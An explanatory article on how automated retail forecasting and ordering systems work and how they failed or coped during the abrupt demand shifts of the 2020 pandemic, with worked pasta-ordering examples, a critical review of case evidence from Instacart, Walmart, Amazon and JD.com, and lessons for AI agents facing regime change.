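# Retail forecasting failures in the 2020 pandemic and what they teach about AI agents when conditions change abruptly

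## How does an automatic ordering system work, and what is a regime change?

Automated replenishment software uses a demand forecast and a stock count to order more goods, with or without human approval. Supermarkets and online retailers use it for thousands or even millions of products, far more than their staff could work out by hand. When the COVID-19 pandemic hit in the spring of 2020, shoppers emptied the shelves of some goods, lockdowns cut demand for others, and sales histories that had guided orders well for years were no longer much use for predicting demand. This episode is relevant to AI agents, which researchers now test on ordering and other long tasks, because it is a rare full-scale case of automatic decision-making that continued while conditions changed abruptly.

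### From a sales record to a delivery

Suppose a shop sells about 100 packets of pasta a day. The quantities in this example are invented, but the timetable comes from Tesco, the largest grocer in the UK. *Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain* (Potter and Disney, 2010) draws on 20 hours of interviews with the people who had developed Tesco's ordering system. Tesco's computers generated orders between midnight and five in the morning, and trucks delivered the goods by six o'clock two days later. The delay between placing an order and receiving the goods is called the lead time.

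The first step is a forecast, an estimate of how much the shop will sell per day. One of the simplest methods is exponential smoothing:

new forecast = old forecast + a × (latest sales − old forecast)

If the old forecast was 100, Monday's sales were 110 and a is 0.2, the new forecast is 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 102. The forecast moves only part of the way to 110 because much of any single day's error is chance, and a forecast that absorbed all of it would react to random variation, as Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* explains. It gives the usual range of a as about 0.1 to 0.3, while Oracle's *Example: Method 11*, a help page for commercial planning software, gives 0.1 to 0.4. The method is called "exponential" because the weight on each day's sales shrinks by a constant proportion as they age, without ever reaching zero. With a at 0.2, Monday's sales carry a weight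 of 0.2, Sunday's 0.16 and Saturday's 0.128.

Tesco's system worked slightly differently, blending average sales over the last one, three and seven days, with weights that depended on the product. It gave more weight to the seven-day average for milk, which sells steadily, and to the latest day for ice lollies, whose sales depend on the weather. Other retailers used far more data, but they also estimated future sales from past records.

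The next step is to set the order-up-to level, which is the target for stock on hand plus stock on order. Each new order brings the total back up to this level. An order placed early on Tuesday arrives on Thursday morning, and Wednesday's order arrives on Friday. So after Tuesday's order is placed, the packets in the shop and on order have to cover sales on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. At the forecast of 102 a day, that takes 306 packets, plus a buffer in case sales exceed the forecast.

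The size of the buffer depends partly on the margin on a packet sold, p, and the cost of a packet left unsold, h. The critical fractile is p/(p+h). Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* that, under the best policy, the shop has stock left over in that fraction of periods and runs out in the rest. With a margin of 90 pence and a leftover cost of 10 pence, the fractile is 90/(90+10) = 0.9, so the shop has stock left over on nine days in ten. The higher the fractile, the more stock it pays to hold. An unsold packet of pasta costs little because pasta keeps, but sandwiches spoil quickly, so their fractile is much lower.

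The order-up-to level also depends on how much sales vary. Suppose daily sales have a standard deviation of 20 packets. Over three independent days, the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √3, or about 35. If demand follows a bell curve, a fractile of 0.9 corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations above the average, which gives a buffer of about 44 and an order-up-to level of 350. At a fractile of 0.5, the buffer would be zero. Baek and colleagues note that this method is exactly optimal only when goods arrive immediately and demand follows a bell curve. With lead times and lost sales, the exact problem is intractable, and the method becomes a good rule of thumb.

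Under the rule in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), the firm orders the target minus its "inventory position", which is stock on hand plus everything already on order. If the result is negative, it orders nothing. Early on Tuesday the shop has 34 packets and another 200 on order, so its position is 234. With a target of 350, the system orders 350 − 234 = 116 packets.

The shop sold 110 packets and ordered 116. It ordered six extra because the forecast rose by two and the target covers three days. This small excess is one source of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from shop to warehouse to factory. Some versions of the rule limit the excess by capping each order. The cap that Baek and colleagues use, a day's forecast plus a margin, would be about 135 packets here.

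On Thursday morning the truck brings the 116 packets. By then the system has already updated the forecast twice and placed two more orders.

Potter and Disney found seven ordering algorithms at Tesco, so not every product went through this exact loop. The order-up-to rule was used for long-life goods that sold in high volume, which made up 65% of sales value. For fresh produce with a life of a day or two, the system ordered the forecast amount and treated anything left over as waste. For slow sellers with a long life, it waited until stock fell to a set point and then ordered whole cases.

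One weakness of the system is that it records sales rather than demand. If 160 customers want a packet on Tuesday and the shop has only 134, the tills record 134. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) explains that sales equal demand if stock remains, but after a sellout they show only that demand was at least that high. The unrecorded part is called censored demand, and it is common in groceries. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) gives the example of discounted rotisserie chickens that sell out well before closing time on a warm weekend, so the data understate demand on the busiest days. Tesco's system partly corrected for this. When a product had no sales for a significant time, the system flagged it as out of stock, added an estimate of the lost sales to the demand record and messaged the store manager to check.

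### Regime change and its lookalikes

Each step in this calculation relies on past data. The forecast averages past sales, the buffer depends on how much those sales varied, and the lead time is the supplier's usual delivery time. A regime change is an abrupt change in the process that generates the data, after which previously learned patterns no longer hold.

"Process" here means everything that produces the numbers, such as how many people shop, how much they keep in the cupboard and how reliably the trucks arrive. If pasta sales jump from 100 packets a day to 250 one Thursday and stay near 250 for weeks because people are eating at home, that is a regime change. It is also a regime change if sales still average 100 but begin to swing between 20 and 300, although a forecast of the average would barely change, or if demand stays the same but a third of deliveries stop arriving. A regime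 change is a sudden, large distribution shift, which is a broader term for any difference between the data a system was built on and the data it receives in use.

Most movements in sales are noise or seasonality rather than regime changes. If average sales are 100 packets a day with a standard deviation of 20, a day of 130 is probably noise, meaning that the process is the same as before and the best forecast for tomorrow is still close to 100. Smoothing keeps the forecast from reacting too strongly to such days. Seasonality is a real change in demand, but one that repeats on a calendar. If pasta always sells better on Saturdays, the system can estimate the increase from earlier Saturdays and include it in the forecast.

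Gradual drift is harder for simple smoothing. *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, from the US standards institute NIST, works through a series that climbs from 6.4 to 22.4 over ten periods. With the smoothing constant *a* set at 0.3, the forecast for the last period is 15.4, which is 7 too low. But nearly all the errors are in the same direction and they build up slowly, so planners have time to notice them and add a trend to the model.

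A planned peak, such as a promotion, most closely resembles a regime change. Demand jumps overnight, and nobody could tell the two apart from the sales data alone. But the company chose the date of the promotion and can enter the expected increase beforehand. At Tesco, category managers reviewed the forecasts daily and adjusted them for promotions, Christmas, weather reports or a football World Cup. A store manager in Cardiff could warn of a big match at the national stadium, when customers would buy much more beer and snacks. A regime change is not scheduled, and there is often no earlier case on record from which to estimate its size.

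On the first day, several of these explanations could account for sales of 250 packets. Baek and colleagues can sort their artificial test series into families (stable demand, shifts in the average, trends, changes in variance, seasonal patterns, spikes and dips) because they generated the series themselves. A retailer gets one new sales figure each day and has to work out afterwards which family it belongs to.

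### How much authority the systems had by 2020

An override is a human decision that replaces or changes a forecast or order the system proposed. Retailers differed greatly in how much they allowed overrides.

In many supermarkets the system only proposed orders. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar et al., 2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores of one chain. Store managers there consistently changed the proposed orders, mostly by moving them from peak days to quieter ones. The regression results suggest that this was often sensible, since the system ignored the labour of handling goods in the store.

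*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes how such an arrangement works day to day in an upmarket European chain. In each store, one designated employee per product group reviews the software's proposals and confirms or changes them, without access to the algorithms behind them. Of 11,343 proposals for packaged meat and ready meals, staff left 8,925 (79%) unchanged, cut 1,780 and raised 638. Staff probably thought through some of the proposals they left unchanged and quickly clicked through others, but the counts don't separate the two.

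The German online retailer Otto had gone further. By 2017, its system bought about 200,000 items a month from other brands with no human intervention, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). The system used around three billion past transactions and 200 variables, including searches on Otto's website and weather information. It reportedly predicted sales within 30 days with 90% accuracy, though that figure means little without the error measure behind it. BusinessMirror's *One German company's gamble on artificial intelligence* (2017) adds that a person could not have scrutinised the variety of products in those orders. In 2019 Otto began using a specially developed AI forecasting system, according to Oncsak's article on the company's own site, *Knowing what will be bought tomorrow*.

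Amazon's programme, called "hands off the wheel", is the best-known case. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by Alex Kantrowitz, traces it to 2012. At that time, Amazon's vendor managers, the employees who bought from brands, still decided how much to stock and where. Textbook machine-learning methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. The team kept trying new formulas, using each to simulate the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of the human buyers. At first, vendor managers saw the predictions in their work tools and used them as advice. From 2015, the system was to act by itself, and senior managers set high targets for the share of actions taken without employee involvement.

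Overrides became harder over time. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report, says that employees could at first change the software's decisions easily. If a brand told Amazon about a coming marketing campaign, a manager could raise the order. Later, anyone who did so had to justify it, and Kantrowitz reports that some interventions needed a category manager's approval. Both accounts rest largely on former employees and unnamed insiders, but they agree that overrides became harder, and Amazon told Bloomberg that it was adding automation across the company. In the marketing example, a manager knew about a planned peak that was absent from the data. A company that discourages overrides because the forecasts are usually better also makes it harder for employees to use that kind of knowledge to correct orders.

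### In what sense such a system is an agent

In AI research, an agent is roughly anything that takes in information about its surroundings and repeatedly acts on them in pursuit of a goal. A forecast alone isn't an agent because it doesn't act, but a forecast combined with an ordering rule that runs without approval is one in a minimal sense. The combined system takes in sales and stock counts, spends money, moves goods, and takes in the results the next night. People fixed its goal by choosing the margin and the cost of leftover stock, which the rule trades off against each other. Where staff confirm each order, the agent is the software and the employee together.

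The system's orders also affect the data it later receives. In Potter and Disney's diagram of the Tesco system, forecasts and outstanding orders feed back into the next ordering decision, as do stock levels once the goods arrive. If an order is too small, the shelf runs empty, which limits the sales used in the next forecast.

The system lacks general reasoning. An employee who hears on the radio that schools will close can work out that more families will be cooking lunch. The formula has no input for such news and no account of why people buy pasta. A large language model can do the formula's job, as in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), where the model receives the state of the supply chain and returns an order quantity. Baek and colleagues instead gave a language model the recommendations of a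 conventional ordering rule, with instructions on when to depart from them. The instructions included warnings that the rule uses the promised lead time regardless of the actual one, gives all past sales equal weight, and cannot detect lost orders or regime shifts.

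## What failed in 2020, and how good is the evidence?

The change in shopping itself is well measured. *The impact of COVID-19 on the UK fresh food supply chain* (2020) compared retail sales of 45 grocery lines over the twelve weeks from 27 January with sales in 2019, and found that volume rose by 12%. Sales of store-cupboard goods were already climbing in the week ending 1 March, about three weeks before the UK went into lockdown. Demand probably rose by more than 12%. The popular press began reporting rationing in supermarkets some weeks after sales had peaked, and sales data do not include what customers wanted to buy but could not find.

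Much less information exists about what the forecasting and ordering software did in those weeks. The ideal evidence would be a retailer's forecasts, resulting orders and eventual sales for the same products before and after March 2020, but no retailer appears to have published such a record. The available evidence is a handful of cases, most of them described by companies, consultants and journalists in 2020, while the disruption was still going on.

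### Instacart's missing items

Instacart is a North American delivery service whose workers, called shoppers, collect customers' groceries from ordinary supermarkets. Instacart doesn't own or reorder the stock, so it has to estimate what each store has. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a shopper will find each product in each store. The model learns from shoppers' records of which items they found and which they didn't. If the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement in advance.

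Vanian's Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported that the share of items found fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. The model had learned from several weeks of data in which customers bought toilet paper only now and then, but they were suddenly clearing the shelves. Engineers noticed the fall and retrained the model. By early June the share had recovered to about 85%, which still meant about twice as many missing items as before the pandemic.

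Instacart's own account is *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its technology chief, Mark Schaaf, evidently from the same spring. Schaaf reported "nearly a 30% drop" in ordered items being found. In response, the team ran the model every 60 minutes, twice as often as before, and more than doubled the number of products it scored. They also cut the history it used from 30 days to one week, and in some cases to three days. Schaaf said they did this because the shortages kept moving, from hand sanitiser one week to flour the next.

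Instacart changed the app as well as the model. Retailers could now send Instacart their per-customer limits on items, and the app applied these limits for more than 350 retailers with over 25,000 stores. The app also began to hide products that were probably out of stock, so a customer who searched for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any.

The two accounts don't quite match. Schaaf dated the drop to the beginning of March and Vanian to the middle. A fall from 93% to 61% is 32 percentage points, or about 34% of the starting level, and neither is "nearly 30%". Vanian wrote that the model had previously run every three hours, while Schaaf's "doubled" implies every two. Vanian put the new data window at up to ten days. Rounding could explain the difference in the size of the drop, and Instacart may have changed the window again between the two interviews. The dates matter more,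 because they determine how long the model ran on outdated patterns before anyone stepped in.

The fall from 93% to 61% was in the share of items that shoppers found, though people often retell it as a fall in the model's accuracy. The two are easy to confuse because Vanian wrote of the "accuracy of a metric", and Fortune updated the story the same day with more information about the metrics. The share found can be low even when the model is right. Suppose the model correctly gives toilet paper a 60% chance of being on the shelf, and 100 customers order it anyway. Shoppers will find about 60 packs, as the model predicted. The share can also recover without better predictions. If the app hides every doubtful product, shoppers will find nearly everything that customers can still order. In a later post, Instacart described this as a trade-off between the selection it shows and the share of items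 found, and noted that too cautious a setting hides goods that are in the store.

The model did get worse, though. According to the same post, it "struggled to keep pace" with changing stock levels, and the gap between predicted and actual availability widened. Out-of-stock cancellations by customers or Instacart also spiked. The post includes no figure for the widening gap, so it is unclear how much the model itself worsened.

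The case is also only indirectly about ordering, because the model predicts availability, not demand. Items went missing partly because the supermarkets had run out. They may have run out because their systems ordered too little or because suppliers couldn't deliver what was ordered, and Instacart's data can't be used to tell which. Instacart had other models that predicted demand for deliveries, so that it could match orders to available shoppers. Schaaf said that queues outside stores and changing opening hours had thrown these "out of whack" as well, but again gave no figures.

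### Walmart, two suppliers and eight weeks of zeros

The main report from the time on ordering systems is The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work*, published on 27 April 2020. A Walmart supply chain manager, who was unnamed because he had no permission to talk to the press, described the program that recommends how much of each product to order. He said its recommendations were changing more often than usual and staff were looking at them more often. This is first-hand testimony from inside the largest American retailer, but it is limited, because the manager gave no example of a wrong order. Frequent changes aren't necessarily mistakes, since a good system would also change its recommendations often if demand was changing quickly. The headline goes well beyond what the manager is quoted as saying.

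The same article contains the clearest case of an oversized order. Joel Beal, co-founder of the analytics firm Alloy, described a client whose product sold 40% more at a major retailer in March. The retailer then placed a huge order for April, as if the rise would last, but demand had already crashed back down. The client knew this and told the retailer to buy less, and the retailer was able to adjust.

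Beal didn't name either company or give a figure for the order. His use of it as an example of "systems" that "haven't caught up" suggests that software produced it, but he didn't say so outright, and a human buyer looking at the March sales could have made the same mistake. Beal said Alloy was seeing this kind of thing "over and over". Alloy sells analytics to consumer goods companies, so he had a commercial reason to tell a story in which a supplier had better information than a retailer's system. Even so, his account includes a definite sequence of events and an outcome, which most of the others don't.

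The evidence for the condiment supplier is weaker. Heaven (2020) reports in *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (MIT Technology Review, 11 May) that a company supplying sauces and condiments to retailers in India needed help with its automated inventory system after bulk orders "broke its predictive algorithms". The source is Rajeev Sharma, a vice president at the AI consultancy Pactera Edge, who said the system had never been trained on such a spike. Heaven does not report how large the orders were, what the system did in response or whether the repair worked, so "broke" could mean anything from absurd orders to a forecast that was somewhat low for a fortnight.

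This story has spread widely, but it still rests on one consultant's account, with no new evidence added. *New behaviors derail old training*, a short item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells the story from Heaven's article. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023) cite the same article in their academic review, *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, when they argue that retailers need to rethink their use of AI.

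Heaven's own reporting was more balanced than the retellings. Pactera Edge told him that "automation is in tailspin", but others said that their systems were "just about holding up" with occasional manual corrections. Featurespace, whose AI detects card fraud, had not been hit too badly, and its engineers only had to adjust for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Accounts varied by source, and the bleakest came from the consultancy that repaired broken systems. Sharma also told Heaven that AI is "a living, breathing engine", which a company cannot set up and leave alone. Pactera Edge sells that upkeep, and so does Accenture, where a managing director used almost the same phrase four months later at an event that Pressman (2020) covered for Fortune in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*.

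At that event, the clothing retailer Stitch Fix described a milder failure. Its software recommends clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. When people began working from home, sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes rose 350%, and the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes with less help from the recommendations. Stitch Fix gave no figure for how much the recommendations worsened. Like Instacart's model, this software did not order stock.

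At many shops, sales stopped altogether. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, which is based on interviews with directors of data science and analytics at several companies, quotes an unnamed manager as saying that the company's automated demand-forecasting models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". The article doesn't identify the company or its products, but closed stores would produce such a record. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, an update to their academic review of retail forecasting, explain that retailers had to mark zeros from closed stores as invalid, along with those from empty shelves. If a model treats these zeros as ordinary sales, it will forecast as though customers had lost interest in the goods, when in fact they couldn't buy them.

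The remark about zeros is a quip, but the rest of the interviews are better evidence. Every manager described the same almost instant shift from predicting demand to reporting what was happening. At 84.51°, the analytics company owned by the supermarket group Kroger, a report once produced monthly or quarterly might now be needed weekly or even daily. Companies put their machine-learning forecasts of demand on hold and used moving averages, or simply looked at what they had shipped the day before. One consumer goods company turned to the models it kept for hurricanes. Taking a forecasting system out of use is a serious step, and it shows that managers had stopped trusting the output. But nobody in the article reports comparing the forecasts with the previous day's shipments, so the interviews don't show that the forecasts were less accurate.

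Some companies switched off their forecasting models, but many kept them running and watched how they adapted. Lydia Hassell, who oversaw more than 100,000 forecasting models at the clothing manufacturer Hanesbrands, kept hers running and ran reports of unusual results weekly instead of monthly.

Software vendors were giving similar advice by the end of March. SAP's *Forecast configuration guidelines to cope with hoarding and out of stocks* (2020), dated 31 March, told retailers that "manual intervention is now needed" to stabilise the supply chain. SAP sells automated forecasting and replenishment, so this admission went against its own interest and deserves some weight. Another SAP post describes retailers that forecast each warehouse's needs from its past shipments to stores, rather than from what customers were buying. They had to make "massive efforts" to correct the warehouse orders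 on top of those for the stores. The technical point is plausible, but the post uses it to promote SAP's own product, which passes changes in store forecasts up to the warehouse automatically.

### Amazon and JD.com, which reported coping

In 2022 Amazon published an account of how its experience with planned peaks, such as Black Friday and its Prime Day sale, had helped it through the pandemic. The account centres on Adaptive Capacity Control, a tool that helps decide which stock to carry when customers are about to buy more than usual and Amazon may not have room to store everything in the right places. By 2019 Amazon's scientists were running it for a few weeks before Black Friday. Yan Xia, one of the scientists, said they went from using it in "maybe two countries eight weeks a year" to perhaps a dozen countries all year round.

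The team had to rebuild parts of the tool to do this. It had started from scratch on each run, and now it continuously updated its settings from past data. Simulating all of the hundreds of millions of items that Amazon stocks was too slow, so the team simulated less than 5% of them and used the results to predict the rest. They also changed the inventory software to favour goods that customers need quickly, such as baby food, over goods that can wait, such as camera lenses.

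The account is informative about what Amazon built but nearly useless for judging how well its systems did in March 2020. It includes no figures for forecast error or stockout rates. It reports that forecast accuracy "improved substantially", without giving a number, and attributes this to a new type of model that the team developed over the following two years. The other improvements are undated, so some may have come long after the first shock.

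Reports from the time are less flattering to Amazon. According to Gizmodo, the company struggled in March to respond to the sudden shift, items such as bottled water and toilet paper ran short, and one- and two-day deliveries arrived several days late. Fortune (2020) reported in May that Amazon's reputation for fast delivery had suffered a little. VentureBeat's *How Walmart uses AI to enable two hour express delivery* notes that in April Amazon's grocery services began to limit the number of online customers by invitation. Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told investors on a call that the company generally spends months preparing for known peaks and that "the COVID crisis allowed for no such preparation" (quoted in Revolutionized's *5 Things We Can Learn From Amazon Prime Days*).

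Olsavsky stressed how the pandemic differed from a planned peak, while the engineers stressed how it was similar. Both can be right, since Amazon could reuse the tools it had for planned peaks but didn't have months of notice. The late deliveries also don't prove that the forecasts were bad. Amazon was short of capacity and had coronavirus outbreaks in its warehouses, so many orders would have been late even with perfect forecasts.

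The most impressive figure comes from JD.com, China's largest retailer by revenue. Adulyasak and colleagues report that AI-based planning of inventory and deliveries helped raise its in-stock rate by 50% in February 2020, after the first outbreak. They don't give the starting rate, so the figure is hard to interpret.

An in-stock rate cannot exceed 100%, so a rate that rises by half must start at 67% or lower. But *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value* (Hu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) puts JD's recent stockout rate below 3%, and an in-stock rate of 97% can rise by only about 3%. On 28 February 2020, *In-depth Report* (Kidron and Wang, 2020), an article on JD's corporate website, stated that online availability across the country had stabilised at over 95%. If this is the same measure and it had just risen by half, it had previously been about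 63%, with more than a third of products unavailable. That would be one of the worst failures on record from that spring, and it is odd that nobody mentions it. It may be more likely that the 50% figure applies only to certain goods, such as masks and disinfectant, or measures something else.

Kidron and Wang describe a sensible response by JD to a useless sales history. JD normally stocked goods according to past sales, but past sales of masks were tiny, so its scientists forecast demand for masks and similar supplies with an SEIR model, the standard epidemiological model that divides a population into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people. They estimated the number of patients in each region and used this to predict where supplies would be needed. JD also filled online orders from nearby shops when its own warehouses ran short, and the daily number of these orders rose to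 nearly five times the normal level.

The 50% figure goes back to *Strengthening supply chain resilience during COVID-19* (2023), a case study by Max Shen and a co-author in the Journal of Operations Management. It finds that the supply chain was "handled well" after JD made small, prompt changes to its existing platforms. Kidron and Wang's article identifies Shen as JD's chief scientist for supply chain management. Shen also co-wrote the paper by Hu and colleagues, most of whom worked for JD. That paper concerns work entered for the Edelman award, a prize for applied operations research. Nobody independent has checked the conclusion that JD's systems made the difference. These ties to JD don't make the data wrong, and JD's staff know its systems better than any outsider could.

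Peer review doesn't solve this. Referees can check the method, but Adulyasak and colleagues classify the study as observational, and there was no version of JD operating without the AI to compare with. Other things also changed over those weeks. The outbreak coincided with the Spring Festival holiday, when part of the logistics staff was away, so availability would have improved somewhat as they returned. The case study itself credits the government, other firms and Chinese society as a whole with controlling the market.

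Hu and colleagues also report that in April 2022, under new COVID-19 restrictions, more than 81% of JD's orders in Jiangsu province arrived later than promised, and complaints about delayed orders in Shanghai rose by 213%. This happened two years after the first outbreak, when JD had all the tools and experience described above. Hu and colleagues attribute the delays to the restrictions rather than the forecasts, which is reasonable, since better forecasts would not have reopened closed roads.

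### What the cases are worth, and what anyone has measured

Instacart is the best-documented failure. The company had little to gain by publicising it, and the account includes before-and-after numbers and the settings the engineers changed. However, both versions come from the company's own staff. The MIT Sloan Management Review interviews are the next-best evidence. They contain hardly any numbers, but people at different companies, some of them named, independently described putting their forecasts on hold. The story of the supplier with the unwanted April order is specific, but it is second-hand and comes from a firm selling analytics. The Walmart manager was a direct witness but reported very little, and in the condiment case a consultant described a client's problem only in general terms. Amazon and JD.com are credible on what they built, but their claims about how well it worked need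 outside confirmation.

None of these sources documents a mistaken order that a system placed entirely without human approval. Such orders very probably existed, given how many products retailers had handed over to software by 2020, but the known cases involve recommendations, forecasts and availability estimates, or an order that either a person or software may have placed. The evidence is also subject to selection bias, because journalists in April 2020 were looking for broken systems and consultants had clients with broken systems to offer them. Retailers whose replenishment software worked well enough had no reason to contact either group.

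Fildes and colleagues looked for published research on how COVID-19 affected forecasting at the level of a single retailer and, somewhat to their surprise, had found none by September 2021. They suggest that retailers' forecasters were too busy to work with academics and that the situation was changing too quickly for academic publishing. They also state that human judgement "inevitably" replaced model-based forecasts for many products in the first phase of the pandemic. This agrees with the interviews, and the researchers know the industry well (one of them, Kolassa, worked at SAP), but they present it as expert knowledge and not as a finding from data.

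Some studies have appeared since, though none fully closes the gap. Adulyasak and colleagues summarise one that used sales records from 42 stores of a North American grocery chain, from January 2018 to 1 May 2020. Its data come closest because they cover a real retailer through the first wave of panic buying. But the study is about detecting panic buying and distributing scarce goods, and its main result is that a new tool "could" improve access to essential products by about 57%. That result describes what the chain might have done and provides little evidence about how its existing forecasts performed.

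*DemandLens* (2025) measures forecast errors for a home product in four sizes from March to June 2020. It uses the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the miss as a percentage of actual sales. Adding data on COVID-19 deaths to the forecasting model reduced this error by 27.3% on average, so a forecast that had been off by 20% would be off by about 14.5%. This suggests that information from outside the sales record was useful. However, the study compares two versions of a model over the same months, not errors before and after March 2020. It was also done later, by researchers who knew that the pandemic mattered and which data to try.

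An actual before-and-after comparison is available only outside ordinary retail. *Forecast reconciliation for vaccine supply chain optimization* (2023) tested several forecasting methods on vaccine supply data from before and after the start of the pandemic. Errors were significantly higher afterwards for all the methods, even though the models had more data to learn from. They grew most at the lowest, most detailed level of the hierarchy, where some forecasts missed by very large amounts. If groceries behave the same way, a company-wide average would hide the worst errors, because a replenishment system has to forecast each product in each store. This is a fairly natural inference, but it comes from a different kind of supply chain.

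IBF, a trade body, has collected figures that are closer to the subject. *Benchmarking forecast error during COVID19* compares forecast errors in 2017–2019 with those in 2020–2022, with separate breakdowns for consumer goods and for food and beverages. It is available to registered users. The comparison can show whether forecasting became harder during the pandemic overall, but the first weeks, when conditions changed abruptly, make up only a small part of the second period.

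Studies of electricity demand forecasts show what good evidence would look like. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) compared day-ahead forecasts with actual demand in American electricity markets, month by month, for March to mid-July of 2019 and 2020. In most markets the errors were larger before May and shrank soon after, and by July the forecasts appeared more accurate than a year earlier. The errors stayed within a tolerable range throughout. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found larger errors in Florida and New York in the four weeks after stay-at-home orders than in the same weeks of 2019. Errors had still been significantly smaller in January 2020, so the researchers concluded that the pandemic was the likely cause. In California, however, the average error from January to April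 was smaller than in 2019.

These results are a reason not to assume that every forecasting system collapsed in 2020, but they don't transfer directly to shops. Total electricity use is summed over millions of households and businesses, while a shop needs separate forecasts for individual products such as pasta. Researchers could also compare the electricity forecasts with actual demand because they had both. Retailers keep their forecasts private, and even a retailer that published them would have no complete record of demand for the weeks when its shelves were empty.

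## Why did the systems order too little and then too much?

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packets of pasta a week. Panic buying raises demand to 300 a week for two weeks, and then demand falls to 60 a week for four weeks while households eat what they have stored.

The surge matches evidence from the period. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) used records of British households' purchases and found large increases in demand for food staples and household supplies in the days before lockdown. There is less evidence for the dip. Edward Anderson, a management professor, predicted in an April 2020 opinion column for UT Austin News, *Consumers Aren’t the Only Ones Who Need to Ration*, that shoppers would discover months of dried pasta at home and stop buying. The supplier whose customer placed a huge order for April, after demand had already crashed, seems to have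 experienced this pattern.

The shop orders once a week and waits two weeks for delivery, so an order placed at the end of week 1 arrives at the start of week 4. The order-up-to level therefore covers three weeks and equals three times the weekly forecast. The smoothing weight is 0.4, which is higher than usual and makes the swings easier to see. The example leaves out a safety buffer to keep the sums short.

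In case A, the shop has a large reserve in the back room, which it draws on during the surge and refills afterwards. Every customer gets pasta, so the tills record all the demand. In case B, the reserve is small, and the shop can put only 150 packets on the shelf in each of the two surge weeks. The table rounds all figures to whole packets.

| Week | True demand | A: new forecast | A: target | A: order | B: recorded sales | B: new forecast | B: target | B: order |
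|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| 1 | 300 | 180 | 540 | 540 | 150 | 120 | 360 | 210 |
| 2 | 300 | 228 | 684 | 444 | 150 | 132 | 396 | 186 |
| 3 | 60 | 161 | 482 | 0 | 60 | 103 | 310 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 120 | 361 | 0 | 60 | 86 | 258 | 0 |
| 5 | 60 | 96 | 289 | 0 | 60 | 76 | 227 | 11 |
| 6 | 60 | 82 | 245 | 0 | 60 | 69 | 208 | 41 |

### Why the order overshoots

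In case A, the forecast after week 1 rises to 100 + 0.4 × (300 − 100) = 180, and the target rises from 300 to 540. Customers have taken 300 packets, so the shop's inventory position has fallen from 300 to 0. (The position here also subtracts what the shop owes the reserve.) The system therefore orders 540 packets. A week later, the forecast reaches 228 and the target 684. The inventory position is 540 − 300 = 240, so the system orders another 444.

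Then the panic ends, and the shop sells only 180 packets in the three weeks that the target of 684 was meant to cover. After week 3 the position is 624, above the new target of 482, so the system orders nothing. The orders of 540 and 444 packets arrive at the start of weeks 4 and 5, after the surge. At the end of week 6 the shop has 444 packets in stock beyond its refilled reserve. Even if demand returns to 100 the next week, the system won't order again until week 8.

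A short formula describes the overshoot. Before each order, the position equals the old target minus what customers have just taken. The order has to replace those packets and also cover any change in the target:

order = demand + (new target − old target) = demand + 3 × (new forecast − old forecast)

For week 1 this gives 300 + 3 × 80 = 540. For week 3 it gives 60 − 3 × 67.2, or about −142. A shop usually can't return pasta, so it orders nothing and carries the surplus forward.

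The system multiplies the change in the forecast by 3 because the target covers three weeks. If delivery took four weeks instead of two, the target would cover five weeks. The first order would then be 300 + 5 × 80 = 700, and the surplus after week 3 would be 276 packets instead of 142. A longer lead time therefore enlarges the swing in both directions. Correcting the lead time during a crisis can also make the target jump. With the forecast at 180, extending the target's coverage from three weeks to five raises it by 360 packets at once.

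Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, turn the same relation into a general result. If demand varies independently from week to week around a fixed average, the variance of orders is at least this many times the variance of demand:

1 + 2La + 2L²a²/(2 − a)

L is the number of weeks covered and a is the smoothing weight. When a is 0.4, the ratio is 5.2 if L is 3 and 10 if L is 5. If L stays at 3, cutting a from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the ratio from 5.2 to 2.6.

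These ratios are long-run averages for a stable process, so they don't measure the effect of a single panic. *Mitigating Transient Bullwhip Effects Under Imperfect Demand Forecasts* (2024) makes this distinction and studies the one-off swing. Its pandemic example is chicken wings, which were overstocked at the beginning and undersupplied by the middle.

A smaller smoothing weight would have made the pasta orders vary less. With a = 0.1, the first order would have been 360 instead of 540. But if demand had stayed at 300, the right target would have been 900, and even the fast-moving forecast in case A would have been too low. The first two weeks of sales don't show whether demand will stay at 300.

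### What empty shelves do to the forecast

In case B the shop sells out, and the tills record only half of what customers wanted. The forecast moves to 120 and then to 132, while true demand is 300. The first order is 150 + 3 × 20 = 210, which is less than half of the 540 in case A and less than one week's demand. The formula is the same in both cases, and the orders differ only because the system in case B has learned from censored demand.

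Censoring also makes the forecast error look smaller than it is. In week 1, the recorded error is 50 packets when the true error is 200, so an alarm triggered by large forecast errors may not go off.

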